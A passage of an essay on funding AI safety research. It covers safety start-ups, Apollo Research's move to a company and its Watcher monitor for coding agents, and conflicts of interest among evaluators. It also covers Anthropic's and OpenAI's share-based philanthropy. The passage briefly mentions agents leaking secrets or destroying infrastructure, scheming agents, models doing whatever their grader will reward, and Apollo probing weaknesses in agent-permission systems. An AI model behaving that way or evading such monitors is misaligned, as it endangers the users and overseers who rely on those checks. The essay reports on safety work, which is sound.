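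Mawby and Landes's other main argument is that success compounds, because the founders and early employees of a successful company can use their money to fund more safety work. They also argue that investors have far more money to offer than donors, and put venture capital in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. Most start-ups fail, though, and a commenter on AE Studio's essay warned that founders tend to copy the risk appetite of investors who own shares in dozens of companies, even though the founders have only one company. AE Studio suggests giving every safety founder a tiny share in the others' companies. This would reduce the founders' financial risk but do less to protect any particular line of research.

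Companies also have a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Mawby and Landes reply that secret research is better than none, and that companies sometimes give discoveries away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seatbelt. The first reply holds only if companies bring new people into the field instead of hiring them from charities. According to Hobbhahn, the people who understand the problem best already work at charities or frontier companies, so a new safety company will probably take some of its first researchers from groups that would have published their work.

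### Whether safety products speed up AI

A reader who was considering building monitors himself raised a different objection with Hobbhahn. Without good monitors on the market, the reader argued, companies might use less AI because they couldn't trust it, so selling monitors would make frontier models more profitable to develop. Hobbhahn replied that monitors may well make commercial AI more useful, but are unlikely to advance the frontier, since hundreds of people at AI companies work on that full-time.

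That reply deals with Apollo's engineers but not with the revenue that safety tools could bring frontier companies. If the tools remain a niche, they won't affect that revenue much. But Hobbhahn also expects a very large market, because businesses will need these tools before they can hand over important work to AI. If he is right, the tools will bring frontier companies a lot of extra sales, and some of the proceeds will pay for training more capable models. He may still be right that the benefits are greater, but he can't expect a huge market and also assume that its side effects will be tiny.

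AE Studio's essay argues, much as Hobbhahn's does, that so many more people work on capabilities than on alignment that any accidental contribution to capabilities from safety start-ups would be negligible. In the comments, one of its co-authors estimated that voluntary restraint slows progress in capabilities by 5% at most while probably halving progress in safety. These are guesses, but they explain why he wants founders to go ahead. AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. The question was about research, and they might answer differently about a product meant to get businesses to use more AI.

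### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research has tested many of these arguments in practice. It stayed under a fiscal sponsor until January 2026, much longer than it had planned when it launched in May 2023. Meanwhile, it became one of the best-known evaluators of scheming. According to *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and evaluated models for all the major AI companies in 2025. By the end of that year, it was hiring an engineer who would run evaluations every couple of weeks.

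Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It would keep working with frontier companies, and a separate team would build products, beginning with a monitor for coding agents. Philanthropists would continue to pay for some of its governance work and research.

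Donors had paid for the charity's work, and a charity can't transfer its assets to private owners for less than they are worth. So Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that value, which the announcement didn't give. An independent valuation is the right precaution, though nobody can value young research very accurately, since its worth depends on products that don't exist yet. Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the charity, but said its remaining funds would go to similar purposes, such as developing the field of evaluations.

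Apollo raised a seed round, led by the venture firm 50Y, to pay for the product work. It didn't disclose the amount, but said investors wanted to buy more shares than it was selling. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Ralston's fund, so several of them chose Apollo at least partly for its effect on safety. Later investors may have other aims, as at Goodfire.

Apollo's main protection against that is its "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of everything else. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. Mission directors hold one of the board's three seats. They would still hold only one if the board grew to five, and would get a second if it grew to six. The announcement gives them no veto, so the other directors can outvote them.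 A mission director can at least see the company's plans and object before it acts, and a resignation would be an embarrassing public warning.

Apollo Research introduced its product, Watcher, in February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale. Watcher runs alongside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, scores each action as the agent takes it, and blocks the dangerous ones. It also analyses past sessions. Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve* explains that the default settings draw on tens of thousands of real agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. It gives the examples of leaking a secret, tearing down infrastructure and pushing private code to a public site. Businesses would pay to avoid any of these problems today, and a scheming agent might cause any of them.

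Apollo has since made Watcher free for anyone who signs up, and invites teams that want to host it themselves to get in touch. It says it monitors trillions of agent tokens a month for engineering teams at growing AI companies and multinationals. That figure measures use, not income, and every free user adds computing costs. Heavy use will give Apollo data that few charities could collect, so transfer from product to research may already be working, but there is no public evidence yet that Watcher can subsidise other work.

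Apollo's research hasn't obviously suffered so far. In May 2026 it ranked evaluations second, behind more fundamental research on whether future models will develop misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. That research is harder to sell than evaluations. Apollo has also made public claims that are unflattering to the frontier companies it works with. A July paper in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* found that commercial reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they predict their grader will reward, and Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

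The monitoring team has also published some of its research, including a comparison of 16 language models as monitors. The team intends to help frontier companies improve their own monitoring, even though Watcher could lose some customers as a result. Apollo has opened an office in San Francisco, and in May it was about to open one in Washington for its governance work.

This is encouraging, but less than a year has passed, and Apollo has been spending money it raised before it needed large sales. The pull that Hobbhahn described will be strongest when the seed money runs low and a new investor asks about revenue. The company's staff page now lists him under "Monitoring & Product", with Alexander Meinke as head of research. A chief executive has to work on the product if it is to succeed, and this leaves someone else to defend the research on most days.

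### Charging the companies under test

Evaluations are the product with the most obvious conflict of interest, because a frontier company that pays for a test usually wants a good result. Only a handful of companies can buy tests of frontier models. An evaluator with five customers of equal size would lose a fifth of its sales if one left over a bad result.

Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should be paid properly if the field is to grow into an established industry. It refuses any contract that would tie payment to the result or misrepresent its findings. It also won't take separate grants or investments from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating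 it.

These are good rules for a single contract, but an evaluator hoping for the next one might still soften a sentence or choose a test the model is likely to pass. The rules also leave out two conflicts that arose after Apollo wrote them. Macroscopic, an early investor in Anthropic, now owns part of Apollo, so one of Apollo's owners may gain when Anthropic does well. Apollo also sells a product, Watcher, that competes with its customers' own. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, the company looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's "auto mode", which decides whether Claude Code may take its next action, and then in a similar OpenAI system for Codex. Watcher does much the same job for the same agents, so a damning report on either system would give users of that agent a reason to install Watcher. Apollo has since decided to concentrate on evaluations from inside AI companies,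 where it could see more but would depend even more on their goodwill.

METR accepts no payment for testing frontier models for risks or for reviewing companies' own risk assessments. Donations provide nearly all its money, though it also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Barnes once said that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier companies.

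This policy makes recruiting harder, and the companies still have some leverage because METR relies on them for free access. Donors can also have preferences about the results, but METR has so many donors that few could do it much damage alone.

Free evaluations also make it harder to sell paid ones, as Ho pointed out. If METR and UK AISI test models without charging, Apollo has to offer something they don't, such as speed, specialist knowledge of scheming or help fixing what it finds. Apollo is right that donors may not be able to pay for testing on the scale the industry will need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information rigorously verify companies' safety claims, as in many other industries. Such auditors could take companies' money more safely if a regulator or a pooled fund chose them and set their fees. Until a system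 like that exists, the public has better reason to trust a verdict on whether a model is safe if it comes from METR, because METR refuses payment. Apollo's contracts are better suited to finding problems that the customer wants to fix.

### Which research has a customer

The table combines Hobbhahn's and Ho's views of what could sell with the experience of the companies above. The last column is the most speculative, because a generous customer or an unusually persistent founder could prove any row wrong.

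| Research | Does a paying customer plausibly exist? | Who might pay | What sales probably won't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tools | Yes, though few work at the frontier | Frontier companies, drug companies, businesses that must explain a model's decisions | Basic research on how networks work, especially if the company gives it away |
| Monitoring | Yes, this is the clearest case | Businesses that run many AI agents | Tests for scheming that no customer has asked for |
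| Evaluations | Yes, but often the company under test | Frontier companies, governments, businesses choosing a model | Public findings that the customer would rather not see |
| Theory | Almost certainly not | Hardly anyone except donors and governments | Nearly all of it |
| Governance | Only for some consulting | Companies improving their procedures, governments that need advice | Proposals for laws that would restrict the customers |

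## Donations made from shares in AI companies

Theoretical research and most governance work have no customers, so they depend on donors. The AI boom has made thousands of people with shares in the companies that build the models rich enough to become donors. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. One percent of what Anthropic, its staff and its founders have promised to charity would exceed Manifund's estimate of all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2026. But by late November neither the company nor its founders had set aside any of the promised money for safety researchers.

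### How a share becomes a grant

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. While a company is private, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company buys them back or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy from staff at a fixed price. In May 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, in which Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the sellers. Someone who sold then and donated the cash gave less than a third of what the same shares were worth in November, but the charity got the money seven months sooner and avoided the risk of the shares losing value.

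A stock market listing lets the public buy a company's shares, but staff and founders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives Anthropic's terms. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November 2026. That period ends on 17 May 2027, or slightly earlier if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders can sell some of their shares after about 180 days but must wait up to a year to sell the rest. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring.

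When the lock-up ends, a donor can sell shares and give cash, or give the shares themselves. American tax law favours giving the shares, because neither the donor nor the charity then pays tax on their rise in value. Suppose an employee has $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing, and would pay 30% tax on a sale (an invented rate):

sell, then give the cash: $1M − $0.3M = $700,000

give the shares: $1M

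Many donors give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that exists to hold such accounts. The donor can claim a tax deduction when the shares go in and recommend grants to other charities later. The charity legally owns the money but nearly always follows the recommendations. The donor can't take the money back but can leave it there for years. US private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no such requirement.

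A gift can therefore count as charity long before any of the money reaches a researcher. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. In an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, says that people who work in AI are already giving and will give more quickly than earlier generations did. Nash has a commercial interest in promoting these accounts, but AI workers' views on how soon powerful AI will arrive do give them a reason to give soon.

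### Anthropic's listing and its three promises

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Before the listing, Anthropic had promised shares to a fund of its own and agreed to match gifts by its staff. Its seven founders had also pledged most of their personal holdings. The table values all three commitments at the offer price. The figure for staff comes from estimates by the news site TechCrunch, and the founders' figure comes from the holdings listed in the prospectus.

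| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | When money could start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70B | No timetable |
| Staff gifts and the company's match | about 800 million | about $66B | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% | about 1,361 million | $113B | Partly from about May 2027 |

Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the three together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The counts in the table are closer to 18% of the 16.9 billion shares that existed or were due on 30 June, so the claim is slightly high.

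The Public Benefit Fund received 5% of Anthropic. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. The first addition could come at $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that these additions are discretionary, so the company could reach a milestone without the board adding any shares.

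The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so no independent charity controls the shares. Anthropic chose this form because it allows more kinds of giving, including direct payments to groups of people. It also exempts the fund from the payout rule for private foundations. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the fund's shares carry no votes, which would mean the managers can't use them to influence the company. Anthropic has promised to publish more in the coming months about how it will govern the fund.

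The fund doesn't seem to be meant for safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's safety and interpretability work has commercial value as well as public benefit, and therefore stays inside the business. The announcement reserves no share of the fund for outside safety research, and its one worked example is helping people whose jobs AI disrupts.

Accounts differ on whether the fund has made a commitment yet. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, calls $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers the fund's first announced commitment. Anthropic says it had already committed that money before it set up the fund. Anthropic's other recent gifts were $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco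 Bay Area.

Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, discusses the pledge in the context of the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. If Anthropic hopes the fund will improve public opinion, payments to displaced workers would probably help more than grants to mathematicians. Groups that campaign for AI laws face a further obstacle because Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic pays for those separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards.

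### Matching what employees give

The staff programme looks more promising for safety research. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, and they choose which causes their donations support. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism.

Anthropic matches each donated share with three of its own for longer-serving staff. People whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later get one matching share. An early employee who gives $1 million of shares therefore sends $4 million to charity, and a recent one sends $2 million. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that at $95 a share the staff had pledged $23 billion and the company would add $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar. If p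 is the part of the pledged shares that earns the higher match:

3p + (1 − p) = 2.3, so p = 0.65

On these estimates, about two thirds of the pledged shares belong to people who joined before mid-2024, when Anthropic was much smaller and closer to its origins as a research lab. These employees are probably the most likely to care about alignment, which supports TechCrunch's reporting.

Some of this money has already gone to charity. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and Protos found in the prospectus that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them, which it paid in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. The company's match for that month alone was twice what Coefficient expected to give in the whole year. If the shares went into donor-advised funds, safety groups may not have received any of the money yet.

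Pledging shares to charity also gives employees some voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for staff other than the founders, which carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reports that an employee's votes in this class depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged. If he is also right that employees can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, those who have pledged the most shares will have the most say among employees over whether that happens.

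### The founders' pledge

The founders' pledge is the largest of the three promises and the least certain. The Associated Press valued it at $112 billion at the offer price. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* allow a check. Each founder has between 241 million and 245 million shares, and together they have about 1.70 billion:

80% × 1.70 billion × $83 ≈ $113 billion

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much they will give at a time or who will receive the money. Any of them could also lose the money in a falling market or die before giving it away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who got rich from AI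 to feel more urgency.

Safety research will also compete with other causes for these donations. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, long before they worked on AI safety together. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has announced that at least one founder will give to a savings programme for American children. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for much larger donations, and animal welfare groups have contacted Anthropic employees. A founder who cares about AI safety might still decide that his company already funds plenty of it, and give everything to global health.

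### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's wealthiest shareholders have made no comparable binding joint pledge, but a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of the company. The Foundation is OpenAI's original non-profit, renamed in the restructuring of October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced a month earlier that the non-profit would hold shares worth more than $100 billion and keep control of the company. The Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to honour a pledge, but it must turn shares into cash before it can pay researchers.

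In June 2026 the Foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. That covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, AI's effect on young people, and the safety of the models, so alignment researchers will get only part of the money. The Foundation promised to share the grants "soon", but Manifund reports that the Foundation hadn't published a list by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell how much is for technical safety research.

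The Foundation has moved faster in its other programmes. Manifund cites a September report in Inside Philanthropy that the Foundation had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. It aims to invest more than $1 billion in a year, but counts approved agreements towards that target, rather than cash sent. By September it had paid out about 0.2% of its $100 billion stake, while private foundations must generally distribute 5% a year. A new foundation can't reasonably spend that much in its first year, but the size of its stake is a poor guide to what researchers can expect soon.

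The Foundation has also published no way for researchers to apply for funding for AI safety work. In August it described its AI resilience team, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, as "still small". It has been hiring, and Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, joined in July.

### What a change in the share price does

Founders and staff have promised shares, while researchers need dollars. One percent of the founders' pledge is a useful unit because it is close to Coefficient's $1 billion budget for catastrophic risks in 2026:

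at $83 a share: 1% × $112B = $1.12B

at $41.50 a share: 1% × $56B = $0.56B

The next table shows the same calculation for all three promises, using the share counts above. The total excludes any shares the board might add to the fund.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Staff gifts and match | Founders' pledge | 1% of founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50, half the offer price | $35B | $33B | $56B | $0.56B |
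| $83, the offer price | $70B | $66B | $113B | $1.13B |
| $87.64, the close on 23 November | $74B | $70B | $119B | $1.19B |
| $97.17, the first day's close | $82B | $78B | $132B | $1.32B |
| $124.50, the fund's first milestone | $105B | $100B | $169B | $1.69B |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the staff gifts and the match together lost $12 billion between TechCrunch's estimate on Thursday and Monday's close. That equals twelve years of Coefficient's giving at its 2026 rate, though nobody had yet made a budget that relied on the money.

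The comparison with Coefficient makes the pledge look too large in one respect, because Coefficient expects to spend its $1 billion in a single year. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to safety research over ten years, they would add about $112 million a year. That would be useful, but it is smaller than Resolution's grant. They would have to give 10% to match Coefficient's 2026 budget each year.

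For a single lab, the form of the gift matters a great deal. Suppose a donor promises 100,000 shares to a lab that spends $4 million a year and has no other income:

at $83: $8.3M ÷ $4M ≈ 25 months

at $41.50: $4.15M ÷ $4M ≈ 12 months

A lab can't safely hire staff for two years on a promise of shares. Once the shares arrive, it can sell them and keep the cash. A donor-advised fund can do the same while the donor decides where to give. Both would miss any later rise in the share price. A charity with salaries to pay should usually accept that, because closing early would hurt it more than having money left over at the end of the project would help.

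### One downturn, several losses

Earlier donors to safety research had made their money in different industries. Every source of funding now depends increasingly on the value of shares in AI companies. If those shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give and venture firms would invest less in safety start-ups. Frontier companies would find it harder to raise money, and their executives would look to cut spending on teams that bring in no sales.

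A lab can appear well diversified and still be badly exposed to this. Take an invented lab with a budget of $10 million. In a downturn, its donors with AI shares halve their gifts and the AI companies cut their contracts by a third:

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donors with shares in AI companies | $4M | $2M |
| Contracts with AI companies | $3M | $2M |
| A foundation with no AI shares | $3M | $3M |
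| **Total** | **$10M** | **$7M** |

No source supplied more than 40% of the lab's money, so its funding looked diversified, but 70% of it depended on the same industry. If a downturn in that industry cut this income, the lab's $3 million in reserves would give it a year to replace the loss without reducing spending. Most of the funders it could ask would also be short of money.

The older funders are also partly exposed to this risk. Tallinn, Macroscopic and Moskovitz were all early investors in Anthropic, though a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. It's unclear how much these donors' giving would fall with Anthropic's share price. Coefficient has long had other sources of wealth, but much of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company also spends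 heavily on AI.

Shares in AI companies don't always rise and fall together. On 23 November the Nasdaq index rose about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. A problem at one company might help its rivals. But doubts about whether customers will keep paying for AI would lower the price of all these shares, and an accident serious enough to bring strict new rules could do the same. After such an accident, the public would want more safety research just when the donors who fund it had become poorer.

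A slump might also slow the development of more capable models and make chips and engineers cheaper, which would help any safety group that still had cash. Donors therefore have good reason to give early and in full while share prices are high, and some foundations have good reason to keep their money in assets unrelated to AI. Governments are less exposed to a slump than private donors, but so far they fund too little of this work to replace them.

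### Whether researchers can criticise their donors' companies

A safety group may need to publish evidence that a company's model is dangerous, or argue for a law that would delay the company's next model. If the group's donors own shares in that company, this work could make them poorer. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price from $83 would reduce the value of the staff gifts and the match alone by more than $6 billion. This can influence the group even if no donor complains, because a director who is about to ask for another grant can see the problem.

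The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict more strongly, because it controls the company whose shares it owns. If it funded research that persuaded OpenAI to withdraw a profitable model, it would reduce its endowment. A foundation that puts its mission first should accept that loss, but it hasn't yet published the grants that would show whether it is willing to fund critics.

Astralis Foundation avoids these conflicts by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Well over a dozen donors in several countries support it, and none dominates. It works on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China, where officials might dismiss a group funded by American AI money. Manifund adds that Astralis is considering work on the oversight of AI companies, where the rule would be especially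 valuable.

Despite the policy, Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, when it expected to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It hopes to make $100 million in grants in 2027. But not every group could follow the policy and still find enough money. As Manifund describes it, the policy also has a gap, because it covers employees but not early investors or former staff, who may own just as many shares.

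One argument for accepting such donations is that they are large, and some safety work would not happen without them. Refusing them wouldn't make the donor's company less powerful, because the money would go to another cause or stay in an account. Employees of AI companies also understand the risks better than most rich people, and some joined because of those risks, so they may support work that a cautious foundation would reject.

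There could also be many of these donors. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees gave $23 billion between them, about 2,650 people would give an average of $8.7 million each before the match. The gifts will vary widely in size, but a lab with 20 such donors could offend several and still have funding from the others. It would depend less on any one of them than Resolution does on Coefficient, its only funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he sees an outsize role for mid-sized donors.

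Twenty donors from the same company still share an interest in its success, and they probably have some friends and opinions in common. A research group can reduce this conflict of interest by taking cash in advance, publishing its donors' names and refusing money from anyone who still runs the company. A gift that has already reached a donor-advised fund is somewhat safer than a promise of shares, because the donor no longer gains when those shares rise in value. However, the donor may still own many other shares in the company and can stop recommending grants at any time.

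How strict a group needs to be about these donations depends on its work. An employee's donation is unlikely to change what a mathematician proves about training procedures, and other mathematicians can check the proof. Readers can't repeat most confidential tests of a frontier model, so they have to trust the evaluator. METR is therefore right to refuse donations from employees of frontier companies, even though this costs it money. Policy groups have a similar reason to refuse them, because opponents will search their accounts for a motive. An interpretability lab that publishes its methods and studies openly available models could accept the money with much less risk, provided it doesn't later offer to certify Claude.
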